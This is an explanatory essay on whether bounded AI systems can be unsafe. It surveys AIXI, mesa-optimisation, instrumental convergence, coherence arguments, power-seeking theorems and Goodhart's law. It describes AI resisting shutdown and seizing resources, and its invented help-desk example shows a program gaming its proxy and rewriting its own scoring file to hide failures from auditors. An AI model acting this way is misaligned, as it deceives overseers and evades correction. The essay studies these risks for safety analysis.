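# Why AI systems that are not general optimisers may still be unsafe

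## What a general optimiser is, and what falls short of one

A general optimiser is a system that searches for the best means to a single stable goal, in any domain and over any kind of action. The best-known arguments that artificial intelligence could cause a catastrophe concern systems of this kind. Some writers say "universal optimiser" instead, and neither phrase is a settled technical term. The standard example is the paperclip maximiser, an imaginary machine that turns everything within reach into paperclips because its goal includes nothing else.

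Nobody has built a general optimiser. The systems people use are bounded systems, meaning that their search, knowledge, range of tasks or consistency of purpose falls well short of the ideal, though how far short the newest ones fall is disputed. Critics of the catastrophe arguments reply that these arguments therefore don't apply to real systems. AI Frontiers' *Today's AIs Aren't Paperclip Maximizers. That Doesn't Mean They're Not Risky* states a third position in its title. To judge between these positions, one has to know what a general optimiser has that other systems lack, which is difficult because the word "optimiser" covers several things.

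### Choosing the best option

In decision theory, to optimise is to choose the option with the highest expected value:

$$a^* = \arg\max_a \sum_o P(o \mid a)\,U(o)$$

Here *a* is an action the system could take, *o* is an outcome, and *P(o|a)* is the probability of *o* if the system takes *a*. The utility, *U(o)*, is a number that measures how well the outcome satisfies the system's goal. The sum multiplies each outcome's utility by its probability and adds up the results, which gives the action's expected value. "Argmax" selects the action with the largest expected value, and *a\** is that action.

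Suppose a courier can take the motorway or a back road, and that arriving on time is worth 10 and arriving late is worth 2. The motorway has a 70% chance of getting her there on time, so its expected value is 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 2 = 7.6. The back road has a 90% chance, so its expected value is 9.2, and she takes it.

The courier's problem is easy because she starts with a list of two roads, a probability for each and a settled view of what matters, none of which comes from the formula. A system that had to consider every possible action in a world it knew nothing about would face a much harder problem.

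### The mathematical extreme

Hutter (2003), in *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, worked out what solving that problem would mean. His ideal agent, AIXI, deals with its environment in cycles. It outputs an action and gets back an observation together with a number, the reward, and its goal is the largest total reward over its lifetime. If the agent already knows the probabilities that govern its environment, the solution is the courier's formula again, with whole policies in place of single actions:

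$$p^* = \arg\max_p \sum_q \mu(q)\,V^{pq}$$

A policy *p* is a rule that gives the next action for every possible history, *V* is the total reward *p* collects in environment *q*, and *μ(q)* is the probability that *q* is the real environment. Hutter considers this part unremarkable.

AIXI drops the assumption that the agent knows *μ* and replaces *μ* with a weighted mixture of all the environments that a computer program can generate, plus some that a program can only approximate. Each environment starts with a weight of 2<sup>−K</sup>, where *K* is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces it, so one that takes ten more bits to describe starts out about a thousand times less likely. As the agent makes observations, environments that predicted them badly lose weight.

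Hutter claims that AIXI is the most intelligent unbiased agent possible. This is a weaker claim than it sounds, because a general optimiser makes the best of what it knows but can still lose every later reward with its first action. In one of Hutter's examples, the first action determines whether every later reward will be 1 or 0, and the right action is different in each of two possible worlds. Any agent that starts without knowing which world it is in, including AIXI, will do terribly in one of them.

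Nobody can run AIXI. *A Gentle Introduction to Quantum Computing Algorithms with Applications to Universal Prediction* (2020) explains that AIXI's calculation runs over all programs, and no method can determine, for every program, whether it will ever halt. Some uncomputable quantities can still be approximated by a program that gives a provisional answer whenever it is stopped and gets close to the truth if it runs long enough, although nobody can tell how long that is. *On the Computability of AIXI* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) shows that no such program exists for the standard AIXI. Part of the reason is that two actions may tie for best, and although either would then do, it is hard to establish that they tie. Leike and Hutter did find such a program for an agent that settles for being within a small margin of the best, once they had also reworked the definition of long-run value.

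Hutter's cut-down version of AIXI, called AIXItl, considers only programs up to *l* bits long and gives each a time limit *t*. Its computation time is on the order of *t* · 2<sup>l</sup>. If *l* is 1,000, which is about enough bits to store one longish sentence of text, 2<sup>l</sup> has 302 digits.

Every system that runs on real hardware falls short of AIXI, so we can't use that fact to tell safe systems from dangerous ones. To judge whether a system is safe, we need to know in which respects it falls short.

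### Four properties under one word

People who call a system an optimiser may have any of four properties in mind. The first is breadth, the range of domains in which the system can act competently. The second is depth of search, which is how many options it examines before acting and how many steps ahead it looks. The third is having one stable goal, which means that the same *U* governs its choices on every occasion, and the system's coherence is the degree to which its choices fit that description. The fourth is a model of its own situation, in which it represents itself as a thing in the world that people could copy, retrain or switch off.

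These come apart, and AIXI is the neatest proof of it. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, compare it to a person playing a video game, who watches the screen and presses the buttons and certainly doesn't believe that the game is simulating him. On AIXI's assumptions, nothing that happens in the environment can overwrite its policy. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) points out a related gap. AIXI itself lies outside the class of environments that AIXI considers, so a world that contained a second AIXI would match none of its hypotheses. The most powerful optimiser in the theory has as much breadth and depth as mathematics allows, and no idea that it exists. (Wyeth and Hutter favour a repaired version, reflective AIXI, whose hypotheses do include agents like itself. It still needs unlimited computation.)

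*The Self-Unaware AI Oracle* proposes a question-answering system deliberately designed without a self-model, so its model of the world contains no concept of "me". The paper argues that such a system would be safe to operate, but presents the idea as preliminary brainstorming.

Here is a rough placement of five more ordinary things on the four scales.

| | Breadth | Depth of search | One stable goal | Model of own situation |
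|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thermostat | One temperature | None | Yes, a number on a dial | None |
| Chess engine | One game | Very deep | Yes, winning | None |
| List of learned rules | Cases like those it came from | None | None inside it | None |
| Language model answering one question | Very wide | Limited | Unclear | Slight |
| Language model running as an agent with tools | Very wide | Greater, and growing | Disputed | Partial, disputed |

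A thermostat senses the temperature and switches a heater on or off to correct it, without comparing alternatives. A chess engine evaluates enormous numbers of possible moves, but its search covers only the game, not the computer it runs on. A spam filter might use learned rules, such as binning any message that contains a certain phrase and comes from an unknown sender. Such rules are heuristics, which usually help in the conditions they were learned in but may fail elsewhere.

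Language models, programs that learn from huge amounts of text to produce more of it, are harder to classify. *Optimality is the tiger, and agents are its teeth*, an essay written as a story, describes one that has no wants, no memory and no picture of itself as a particular machine, and can't plan beyond a single pass through its network. A user asks it for a better way to get a lot of paperclips by tomorrow. It replies with a few lines of code that would prompt the model for ideas, prompt it again for a program to carry out each idea, and run the programs. If the user runs the code, the model stays the same, but the loop around it has a goal and tries many ways to reach it. In the story's imagined continuation, the loop improves itself into something lethal, which is conjecture and depends on many other things happening along the way. Models running in a loop with tools are now ordinary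 products.

People disagree most about the last row of the table, and the systems it describes keep changing. Much of the theory predates such systems and was developed with abstract agents, image classifiers and maze-solving programs in mind. The models of 2026 are far broader, so anyone arguing that today's agents are nowhere near general optimisers can no longer rely much on their being narrow. They have to argue instead that the agents lack depth, pursue inconsistent goals or have a poor grasp of their own situation.

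### Optimising and being a product of optimisation

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) counts a system as an optimiser only if it searches internally through possible outputs, plans or policies for those that score high on an objective that the system explicitly represents. Behaviour alone therefore can't establish that a system is an optimiser. The paper uses a bottle cap to show that something can be optimised without being an optimiser. The cap keeps water in a bottle extremely well, but it doesn't search for ways to do so, and the optimiser is the human who designed it. Likewise, training an image classifier is a search through possible settings of the network for those that give few errors, but the finished classifier usually doesn't search for anything.

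Hubinger and colleagues' other example is biological. Evolution favours organisms that leave descendants, but a plant follows heuristics that evolution selected in advance, without trying to leave descendants. Humans do plan, often for ends that evolution never favoured, such as having no children. Hubinger and colleagues call a learned system that does its own searching a mesa-optimiser. Their main worry is that its goal may have matched the intended one only during training, so that it competently pursues the wrong goal in new conditions. Other researchers call this failure goal misgeneralisation.

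*Selection vs Control* objects that defining optimisers by internal search excludes too much. A heat-seeking missile hits a very small target, but it can't try a thousand flight paths and keep the best. It has to steer along a single path as it flies, probably by fixed formulae. *The ground of optimization* instead defines an optimising system as a whole physical system, whatever its internal machinery, that moves from a wide range of starting states towards a small set of target states and keeps doing so when something disturbs it. A tree qualifies because it will sprout a new trunk if someone cuts it off at the base. The bottle cap again fails to qualify, because a water molecule outside the bottle has no tendency to go back in.

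Whichever of these we call an optimiser, the difference between them changes what to fear. *Selection vs Control* makes this point, but warns explicitly that nobody understands such systems well enough to be confident. A controller with no search inside might still push hard towards something nobody wanted and do serious damage, but it wouldn't plan a betrayal.

The same goes for a list of rules, provided that something selected the rules. Selection here means any process that keeps what scores well and drops the rest, whether or not anything in the process plans. Examples include evolution, the training of a neural network, and a manager renewing the contract of whichever supplier reports the best numbers. If the process runs for long enough, what survives will tend to score well, even if none of it contains a representation of the score.

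### An invented help desk

A hypothetical software company wants its help-desk program to solve customers' problems. It can't easily measure that, so it scores the program on tickets closed per hour. A ticket counts as closed if the program marks it closed and the customer doesn't reopen it within a day. The score is a proxy, a measurable stand-in for what people want. The program is a list of learned rules for sorting and answering messages. Each week the company runs twenty slightly different copies, keeps the one with the best score and deletes the others.

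One week, a new copy answers every message with a link to the help pages and marks the ticket closed. Some customers reopen their tickets, but most give up, and the closure rate rises from 12 tickets an hour to 90, so the company keeps that copy. Scoring well on a proxy without doing what it was meant to measure is called gaming, specification gaming or reward hacking. No part of the program worked out that closing tickets is easier than solving problems. The new rule arose by accident, and the company's weekly comparison selected it. In terms of the formula, the company rather than the program ran the argmax, over copies of the program, with the closure count as *U*.

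The definition of "closed" sits in a settings file, which the program can write to because it has to update the ticket labels stored there. Some weeks later a copy appears with a rule that overwrites the wrong line, and from then on reopened tickets count as closed too. The score jumps again, and the company keeps this copy as well. This is rule rewriting, in which a program changes the rules, limits, memory or scoring that govern its own behaviour. It is worse than gaming in one practical respect, because it hides the reopened tickets that could have alerted an auditor to the earlier trick.

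Then the mix of tickets changes. Nearly all of them used to be about forgotten passwords, and for those the link to the help pages quite often worked. In spring the company switches to a new billing system, and half the messages now come from people it has charged twice. They get the page about passwords, which doesn't address their problem. Nobody has changed a rule this time. Drift is a gap between what a system does and what people intended that grows as the system's surroundings or its own contents change.

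By the table's standards this program is about as far from a general optimiser as software gets. It is narrow, does no search, and has no goal or model of itself. It still goes wrong in three ways. A sceptic can fairly answer that it is also easy to fix, because a manager can read the complaints and restore the settings file, and the program, which has no representation of her, does nothing to stop her. Many of the arguments for catastrophe depend on machines that would resist, usually through instrumental convergence, the thesis that agents with very different final goals would seek the same means, such as resources and survival. It isn't obvious how a list of rules that angers customers could lead to a catastrophe. But the manager's repair also depends on two things the example assumes, that the complaints reach her in time and that she can stop the system without doing too much harm.

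Two questions remain. The first is whether real bounded systems fail in these ways, which experiments and records of deployed systems can answer fairly directly. The second is whether such failures could grow into a catastrophe or would stay on the scale of a help desk's mistakes. A yes to the first would not settle the second, which also depends on how much people hand over to such systems and whether anyone can still intervene once the damage shows.

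## Arguments for catastrophe that assume a general optimiser, and objections to them

The classic argument for catastrophe concerns machines that, unlike the help-desk program, would stop a manager who came to repair them. It assumes only that the machines have a goal and that the repair would interfere with it, not that they are malicious.

### The classic argument

*The Basic AI Drives* (Omohundro, 2008) gave an early version of the argument, and *The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012) developed it. Omohundro's example is a chess-playing robot. In *AGI-08 Talk* (Omohundro, 2009), the transcript of a talk on his paper, he predicts that unless its designers are very careful, such a robot will resist being switched off, break into other machines to copy itself, and steal resources.

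The steps below combine the two versions. Each step has a note on whether it requires the system to optimise, and on which of the four properties from the last section it requires: breadth, depth of search, one stable goal, or a self-model (a model of the system's own situation).

1. A system of almost any level of intelligence could have almost any final goal. Bostrom calls this the orthogonality thesis, and by intelligence he means skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends. The system doesn't have to optimise here, because the claim is only about what could exist, though it presupposes a stable goal.
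2. A powerful enough system can change its own software and hardware, and an improvement made today pays off for the rest of its existence. It therefore has reason to study itself and improve itself. It has to optimise, and it needs a stable goal, a self-model and enough depth to look far ahead.
3. While examining itself, it removes its own inconsistencies, until it behaves as if it maximised expected utility. It has to optimise at least roughly already, and it needs depth and a self-model. A fully stable goal is the result of this step.
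4. It protects its goal from alteration, since a future version with another goal would do nothing for the present one. It has to optimise, with a stable goal, a self-model and some depth.
5. It protects itself, because a chess robot that someone has switched off plays no more chess. The requirements are again optimising, a stable goal, a self-model and some depth.
6. It acquires space, energy, matter and computing power, which help with almost any goal, and the goal gives it no reason to spare whoever has them now. It has to optimise, and it needs breadth as well as depth and a stable goal. A chess engine will never come across the option of stealing electricity.
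7. If it is capable enough, it succeeds at humanity's expense. This needs optimisation with more breadth and depth than its human opponents have.

The standard examples of instrumental convergence are self-improvement, goal preservation, survival and resource acquisition. Bostrom adds better technology.

Omohundro said it made no difference whether engineers built the system from neural networks, theorem provers or genetic algorithms. But he had defined an intelligent system as one that tries to accomplish a goal by taking the actions most likely to accomplish it. That is close to the courier's formula, so his argument covers only optimisers, whatever they are built from.

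Giving an agent a modest goal does not obviously make it safe. Bostrom considers an agent that has to make exactly 32 paperclips. After making them, it could keep using resources to check the count indefinitely, provided that checking has no downside for it and no other action has a higher expected utility. An agent that stopped when it was fairly sure would not keep checking, so the danger here comes from the maximising rather than from the goal. Bostrom also allows that gathering more resources may often not be worth the effort for an agent that has no easy way to get them or lacks the technology to use them. Today's systems are much closer to that description than to his superintelligence with self-replicating space probes.

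### Carlsmith's six premises

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith wrote a more careful version in a 2021 report for the funder Open Philanthropy. The premise labels in the table come from *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad, 2026). Carlsmith's claims are about the period up to 2070. He states each one on the assumption that the earlier ones hold, but Thorstad drops that assumption. The last column is an assessment of what each premise requires of the system.

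| Premise | Claim | Does the system have to optimise? |
|---|---|---|
| Possibility | It will become possible and affordable to build relevantly powerful, agentic AI | Yes, to a degree: breadth, depth, a goal |
| Incentives | People will have strong incentives to build it | No, this concerns people |
| Alignment Difficulty | Aligned systems will be much harder to build than misaligned ones that still look attractive to deploy | Yes, to a degree: a goal stable enough to be the wrong one |
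| Power-Seeking | Some of the misaligned systems will seek power over humans in high-impact ways | Yes: stable goal, depth, usually a self-model |
| Disempowerment | The problem will grow until humanity has lost all its power | Yes: breadth and depth, plus a self-model to resist shutdown |
| Catastrophe | That loss would be an existential catastrophe | No, this is a judgement of value |

These premises are weaker than those of the classic argument. None of them mentions maximising anything, and a system could be "relevantly powerful and agentic" while falling well short of a general optimiser. But as Thorstad points out, the leading defences of Alignment Difficulty and Power-Seeking rely on instrumental convergence. The defence is that power is useful for many different goals, and that it is hard to find a useful goal for which power would be worthless. This reasoning assumes an optimiser,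 even though the premises it supports do not mention one.

### The coherence argument

No existing system has perfectly consistent preferences, so the classic argument needs a reason to expect capable systems to acquire them. The usual reason is that a system with inconsistent preferences can accept a series of trades that together lose it money.

Suppose a software agent rents one server for its owner, in Dublin, Oslo or Frankfurt. It prefers Oslo to Dublin, Frankfurt to Oslo, and Dublin to Frankfurt, and it will pay £1 for any move to a place it prefers. It starts in Dublin with £10. A dealer who knows its preferences makes it three offers.

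| Offer | Server afterwards | Money afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Dublin for Oslo, at £1 | Oslo | £9 |
| Oslo for Frankfurt, at £1 | Frankfurt | £8 |
| Frankfurt for Dublin, at £1 | Dublin | £7 |

The agent regarded every trade as an improvement, but it now has the server it began with and £3 less. The dealer can repeat the cycle, and after nine trades the agent is in Dublin with £1.

No utility function fits such preferences, because it would need *U*(Oslo) > *U*(Dublin), *U*(Frankfurt) > *U*(Oslo) and *U*(Dublin) > *U*(Frankfurt), which would make *U*(Dublin) greater than itself. The expected utility theorem, which goes back to John von Neumann's work in the 1940s, says that an agent chooses as if it maximised expected utility if its preferences meet several conditions, one of which rules out cycles. Omohundro takes this to mean that any agent that doesn't meet them all can be exploited,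 by which he means that it can lose resources and get nothing it values in return.

He grants that markets and evolution remove only those weaknesses that some competitor is currently exploiting. A machine that redesigns itself could look for every possible weakness and remove each one that doesn't take too many resources to fix. At the limit, it would be the rational agent of economics textbooks. *Responses to catastrophic AGI risk* (Sotala and Yampolskiy, 2015), a survey of the field, repeats this reasoning. The reasoning works only for a system that understands its own design and can change it. For any other system, the pressure to remove weaknesses has to come from outside, from training or from competitors.

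### Whether avoiding exploitation means maximising

*Will AI Avoid Exploitation?* (Bales, 2023) rejects this way of predicting what AI will do. According to a summary by Harris, the method would work if three claims were true: that AI will avoid exploitation, that avoiding exploitation means maximising expected utility, and that we can predict the behaviour of agents that maximise it. Bales argues that all three are false. The example of the server agent shows a difficulty with each claim.

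Avoiding exploitation takes effort that may not be worthwhile, as Bostrom himself says, although people often cite him beside Omohundro on this subject. An agent that doesn't expect to meet clever bookmakers, or never bets, loses little by having some incoherent beliefs and saves the effort of correcting them. Even the server agent can limit its losses by planning ahead. If it knows that the dealer will leave for good at the first refusal, it can pay £1 for Oslo and then refuse, because carrying on would take it back to Dublin with £7. A dealer who keeps coming back is harder to escape. The best reply is that agents handling real money will meet people looking for weaknesses, and that their owners will pay to have the costly ones removed. That is plausible, but it gives reason to expect repairs only where somebody is losing money, not consistency everywhere.

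The philosopher Elliott Thornley argues that an agent can avoid exploitation without maximising a utility function. An agent may have no preference between two options without rating them as equal. Suppose the server agent prefers Dublin with £10 to Dublin with £9, but has no preference between either of these and Oslo. If it rated Oslo equal to both, it would have to rate them equal to each other, which it doesn't. So no utility function represents its preferences. A dealer might offer to swap Dublin with £10 for Oslo, and then Oslo for Dublin with £9. But if the agent never accepts anything worse than an option it has already given up, it will refuse the second swap and lose nothing.

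One reply is that the rule can restrict the agent's choices more over time. Once the agent has given up Dublin with £10, it will always refuse to leave Oslo for Dublin with £9, just as if it preferred Oslo. After thousands of trades, it may have so many commitments of this kind that it is hard to distinguish from a maximiser. How closely it resembles one depends on the offers it receives.

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, objects that the conclusion of the coherence argument has almost no content, because utility functions can rank whole histories as well as outcomes. For example, a function could assign 1 to every history in which the server agent accepts all the dealer's offers, and 0 to the rest. The agent maximises this function perfectly while going round in circles. The help-desk program likewise maximises a function that assigns 1 to any history in which it follows its rules. If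 every possible behaviour maximises some utility function, then the claim that advanced AI will behave like a utility maximiser doesn't predict that it will seize resources or do anything else in particular.

The prediction has content only if one adds the assumption that the utility function concerns results in the world, such as how much money the owner has in December. Defenders have a decent reason to assume this, since companies train and buy AI systems to get results. But that reason comes from economics and from how people train machines, not from the theorem.

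### From useful to catastrophic

Thorstad, also a philosopher, assumes for the sake of argument that future systems will pursue goals fairly consistently. He mentions the further objection that AI systems may not be well described as optimising goals at all, which he credits to the 2025 journal version of Bales's paper, but sets it aside. He objects instead that discussions of instrumental convergence conflate three claims of very different strength.

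Goal Realization is the claim that certain things, such as money or power, would raise the chances of achieving a wide range of goals in a wide range of situations. Goal Pursuit is the claim that a wide range of intelligent agents would be likely to pursue those things. Catastrophic Goal Pursuit is the claim that such agents would be likely to pursue them so far that success would permanently disempower humanity, with existentially catastrophic results. Carlsmith's conclusion depends on Catastrophic Goal Pursuit. Bostrom, in defining instrumental convergence, states Goal Realization and infers Goal Pursuit from it.

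Thorstad uses himself to illustrate the gaps. Money would help with many of his goals, but it doesn't follow that he would rob a bank tomorrow if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law. He does pursue money by working for a salary, but that is far from trying to rule the world. Anyone who argues from the usefulness of power to a catastrophe has to show that AI systems would care so little about everything else that they would accept the ruin of humanity to gain power.

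The most common attempt to show this is what Thorstad calls the argument from misalignment. According to this argument, people will soon deploy many misaligned agents, and misaligned agents would probably pursue power to a catastrophic degree. Thorstad replies that "misaligned" changes meaning between the two premises. A system that cares slightly too much about whether people drink green tea is misaligned but harmless. The argument requires systems that are drastically misaligned, either because they give far too little weight to avoiding human disempowerment, or because some other goal can become valuable enough to outweigh it.

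Defenders usually say that drastic misalignment could arise from badly stated goals. The computer scientist Stuart Russell imagines people asking a superintelligent system to cure cancer as fast as possible, and the system giving everyone on Earth tumours to run more trials. When Thorstad put the case to GPT-4o, a language model he describes as far from the best, it refused on the grounds that the purpose of curing cancer is to save lives and reduce suffering. He concludes that systems with this much moral understanding are much less likely to exploit a careless instruction than a machine whose programmers had to write its goal as a formula. He is also unimpressed by the argument from goal misgeneralisation, because its examples often involve very simple systems, such as a game-playing agent that learned to collect keys when its trainers wanted it to open chests.

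The GPT-4o exchange is weak evidence. It shows that the model can explain why the plan is wrong, but a person who can explain why fraud is wrong may still commit it. Language models have also gamed tests whose purpose they could describe correctly, which counts against the claim that understanding an instruction keeps a system from exploiting it. Still, none of those cases is nearly as extreme as giving everyone tumours, and Thorstad's main point is about degree.

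Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025), in *Misalignment or misuse?*, give the best reply to the objection about how much power a system would seek. The philosopher Nathaniel Sharadin argues that gathering extreme amounts of power doesn't generally serve a goal better than gathering moderate amounts, and that disempowering humanity has drawbacks as well as benefits. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung answer that the drawbacks shrink as the system's superiority grows, and would be small for a sufficiently superior machine. They also distinguish closed-ended goals, such as having fun tonight, from open-ended ones, such as maximising pleasure, which have no limit in time or space. More power always helps with an open-ended goal, and they think developers have strong incentives to build systems with such goals. They add that a better specialised method wouldn't necessarily displace power-seeking, because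 a system that can do many things at once could do both. For example, drinking water may matter most for staying alive, but people who drink water also look after their health in other ways.

Thorstad thinks most people find the prospect of world domination rather unappealing, whereas Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, following Carlsmith, find it plausible that many people would take control of humanity if they could do so securely. Neither side has data, and the second claim is hard to test, since hardly anyone has been in that position. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung's reply concerns artificial general intelligence, which they define as AI far better than humans at practically all intellectual work. Applying the reply to weaker systems would require a separate argument that they too could take over with little effort or risk.

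### Counting goals

Some researchers tried to prove a version of instrumental convergence, partly because such informal arguments had failed to persuade sceptics. Thorstad focuses on the theorems that Alexander Turner and colleagues published in 2021, which most later attempts build on.

Their model is a map of states. At every step the agent moves to a state, or stays where it is, and collects the reward attached to that state. Later rewards count for less, by a factor *γ* per step. A state's power is roughly how well an agent could do from there, averaged over the goals it might have:

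$$\text{Power}_c(s,\gamma)=\frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}_{R\sim c}\left[V^*_R(s,\gamma)-R(s)\right]$$

*R* is one possible assignment of rewards to states, and *c* gives the probability of each assignment. *V\** is the total reward the agent would collect from state *s* onwards by acting optimally. Subtracting *R(s)* removes the reward for already being in *s*, and the fraction at the front keeps the result finite as *γ* approaches 1.

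In a very small map, an agent can either shut down, which leaves it in a single state for ever, or enter a room with two states and move freely between them. The three states carry rewards of 1, 2 and 3, in one of six equally likely arrangements. Shutdown has a power of 2, the average of the three rewards. Either state in the room has a power of about 2.67, because the agent can settle in the better of the two. If the agent cares mainly about the long run, entering the room is the best move in four of the six arrangements. If the room had ninety-nine states, shutting down would be best in only one arrangement in a hundred.

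Turner and colleagues compared two states where the futures available from the first include a copy of those available from the second, once some states are relabelled. They proved that at least as many ways of shuffling the rewards give the first state more power as give the second more. They proved a similar result for actions, which implies that keeping options open tends to be optimal. Since shutdown closes every option, optimal agents tend to avoid it. Turner and colleagues also conjectured that when the agent gives enough weight to future rewards, optimal policies tend to gather resources to the detriment of other agents.

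These theorems assume a stable goal, in the form of fixed rewards. They also assume that the agent plans as far ahead as the environment allows, since they describe optimal policies. They don't require a self-model, because they treat shutdown as a state like any other.

Thorstad raises three difficulties, one of which is that the theorems address the wrong premise. A tendency to avoid shutdown would help explain why nobody could stop an agent already set on disempowering people, but it doesn't show that agents would be set on this in the first place. Power in Turner's sense only means being well placed to achieve one's goals, which is also useful to an agent that wants to save the whales. Thorstad also cites the philosopher Dmitri Gallow, who argues that disempowering humans might even reduce an agent's options, because it could leave the agent with fewer others to interact with.

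Thorstad then replaces the single shutdown state with "Dreamland", an enormous network of connected states that an agent can enter but never leave, where it does only harmless things like counting sheep. If Dreamland is large enough, the same theorem implies that most ways of assigning rewards favour going there. Either the danger has a remarkably easy remedy, or a sophisticated agent would notice that the sheep-counting states are much alike and value them about equally. Thorstad has some sympathy with the second answer. But accepting it means admitting that the number of states is a poor guide to what an agent will do, and the argument that agents would avoid shutdown relied on that number.

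His last objection is that we learn little about an agent by shuffling its values. Suppose a man values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. If we add blackmailing and murdering her to his options, most ways of shuffling his values give a crime the highest value, yet he is no more likely to commit one. Neither a person's upbringing nor an AI system's training sets values at random.

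That objection is hard to answer if "most goals" means most of the goals one could write down. A defender can instead make a narrower claim about the goals that training can't distinguish. Training separates goals only by how well they score, so goals that differ only in situations that never came up in training remain possible. It might still matter that most of these remaining goals favour staying switched on. But the argument then depends on how large this set of goals is and what is in it, and neither follows from the theorem.

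### How much goal-directedness

Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, finds a similar ambiguity in the term "goal-directed". Commercial pressure, training and coherence arguments may each give reason to expect systems that are goal-directed in some sense, but it isn't clear that they give reason to expect the kind that would try to control everything.

Grace uses the word "pseudo-agent" for any machine that pushes towards a goal without maximising a utility function. By that standard, every real machine with a goal is a pseudo-agent, and so are humans. Pseudo-agents vary enormously, which Grace illustrates by gradually improving an imaginary thermostat until it invests in research, influences the surrounding culture and builds a mining empire, all to keep one room at 68 degrees. She also imagines a pseudo-agent near the weak end of the range, a household robot that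 runs on a huge number of if-then rules, such as moving north whenever it is in the hallway. The robot might tidy a house very reliably, but it would have no tendency to find strange new ways of tidying, or to make itself more consistent, unless some of its rules happened to lead there.

Even a system that tried to become consistent might fail. In another of her examples, an agent prefers apples to bananas, rates bananas and oranges equally, prefers both to pears, and prefers pears to apples. It notices that its treatment of oranges and pears is inconsistent and decides to value them equally. It still prefers apples to bananas, bananas to pears, and pears to apples, so its preferences remain circular. Grace guesses that repairs usually work better than this, but she says she doesn't know.

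She gives commercial reasons both for and against building systems that pursue objectives. Customers would pay for such a system because it saves them the job of deciding what to do next. But if strong maximisers do damage whenever someone states a goal slightly wrong, customers will notice long before a catastrophe. Employers, similarly, often prefer staff who follow the rules to staff who advance the company's interests in unforeseen ways. She expects the market to settle on systems well short of maximisers, though probably with more agency than would be good for society, because some of the harm falls on people who aren't the customers.

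The growing length of tasks is the best argument that the market will eventually demand systems with deep planning and stable goals. A user who asks for five minutes' work can step in when the system gets stuck. A system that works alone for a week will run into obstacles that nobody listed in advance, and if it drops the objective at the first of them, the customer has wasted a week. As people hand over longer jobs, they will pay for systems that keep hold of an objective, plan several steps ahead and find ways round problems, and developers will train for these abilities. This seems right, but an objective that lasts only as long as the job is weaker than the goal in the classic argument. It gives the system a reason to get whatever the job requires, but usually no reason to secure resources for long after the job ends.

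Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung respond to the view that future AI might run on competing heuristics, each active in its own context, with no overall goal. People who hold this view often cite model-free reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards which actions work in which situations, without building an explicit model of its environment. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung reply that such training doesn't rule out planning, because a network may learn to plan internally if planning earns more reward. They add that even if a system couldn't plan, training would still have selected its heuristics for their usefulness, and the useful ones might include gathering power. They claim only that the argument is credible, and say that establishing it would take extensive empirical evidence.

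Some critics go further and argue that training works against fanatical maximisers, meaning systems that would sacrifice anything for one fixed goal. Developers want good answers quickly and have no use for perfect ones that arrive much later. They also delete or retrain systems that cause obvious trouble. A bid for power brings a system nothing unless it succeeds, and any earlier version that tried and failed would have left no successors. A system that accepts replacement gets more computing power and a newer version. Over many generations, developers would select for docility, much as people did when they bred dogs from wolves.

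This is a good argument against expecting fanatics, at least while AI improves gradually and people can still defeat a system that misbehaves. It doesn't establish safety, because people can only select against what they notice. The help-desk company would have deleted a copy that insulted its customers, but it kept the one that hid the reopened tickets, which was not fanatical. Where supervisors catch open misbehaviour but miss the concealed kind, the same selection favours concealment. Owners who gain from the harm may also notice it and keep the system anyway.

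### What follows if the argument fails

*Extinction Risks from AI* (Kovarik, van Merwijk and Mattsson, 2024) examines the hypothesis that pursuing virtually any stated goal to the extreme would lead to human extinction. It explicitly assumes agents capable of arbitrarily powerful optimisation and takes no position on whether such agents are realistic. It warns that the hypothesis concerns only the limit of extreme optimisation and doesn't specify how much optimisation would be too much. The argument therefore can't be refuted by observing that current systems are bounded, but as it stands it doesn't show that those systems are dangerous either.

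According to the classic argument for catastrophe, a general optimiser with the wrong goal will seek power, and if it is capable enough, the result will be a catastrophe. A critic who shows that a system isn't a general optimiser has shown that this argument doesn't apply to it, but the system may still be unsafe for other reasons. For example, Sotala and Yampolskiy describe a danger that doesn't depend on a general optimiser, in which people come to rely on AI for so many decisions that they can no longer replace it.

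## Mathematical results on gaming: what a selection process needs

Gaming requires only options that differ, an imperfect proxy and a process that keeps whatever scores best, as the invented help desk illustrates. Several theorems describe when such selection goes wrong, and most assume little or nothing about how the process works internally.

### Goodhart's law

In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart observed that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once people use it for control. The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern gave Goodhart's law its usual wording: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

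*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four forms of the law. In the regressional form, the score is the goal plus noise, so the top scorers are partly lucky. In the extremal form, selection reaches unusual options where the usual relation between score and goal no longer holds. In the causal form, someone raises the score through a feature that accompanies the goal without producing it. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao et al., 2022) gives the length of an answer as an example. In the adversarial form, someone with other aims works out how to exploit the score.

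Only the adversarial form requires anyone to plan. The help-desk copy that answered every message with a link is an example of the extremal form, if ordinary copies that closed more tickets also solved more problems. *Embedded Agency* (2019) describes this form as harder to anticipate than the regressional one, because behaviour changes sharply as selection gets stronger.

### Keeping the best of n

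Suppose a company makes versions of a program at random. Each version has a true value *V*, which follows a standard normal distribution, the bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The company can see only a score, which equals *V* except in one version in a thousand, where a glitch adds 20 to the score without changing *V*. The company makes *n* versions and keeps the one with the highest score.

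If no version has the glitch, the company gets the best one, with an expected *V* of 1.54 for ten versions, 2.51 for a hundred and 3.24 for a thousand. If exactly one version has the glitch, the company picks that version, and its expected *V* is 0, the same as for a version picked at random. The chance that none of *n* versions has the glitch is 0.999<sup>n</sup>, which is 0.37 for a thousand versions. For a thousand versions, the cases with no glitch therefore contribute 0.37 × 3.24, or about 1.19, to the expected *V*. Cases with two or more glitched versions add about 0.18, because the company then picks the best of those, and the total is about 1.4.

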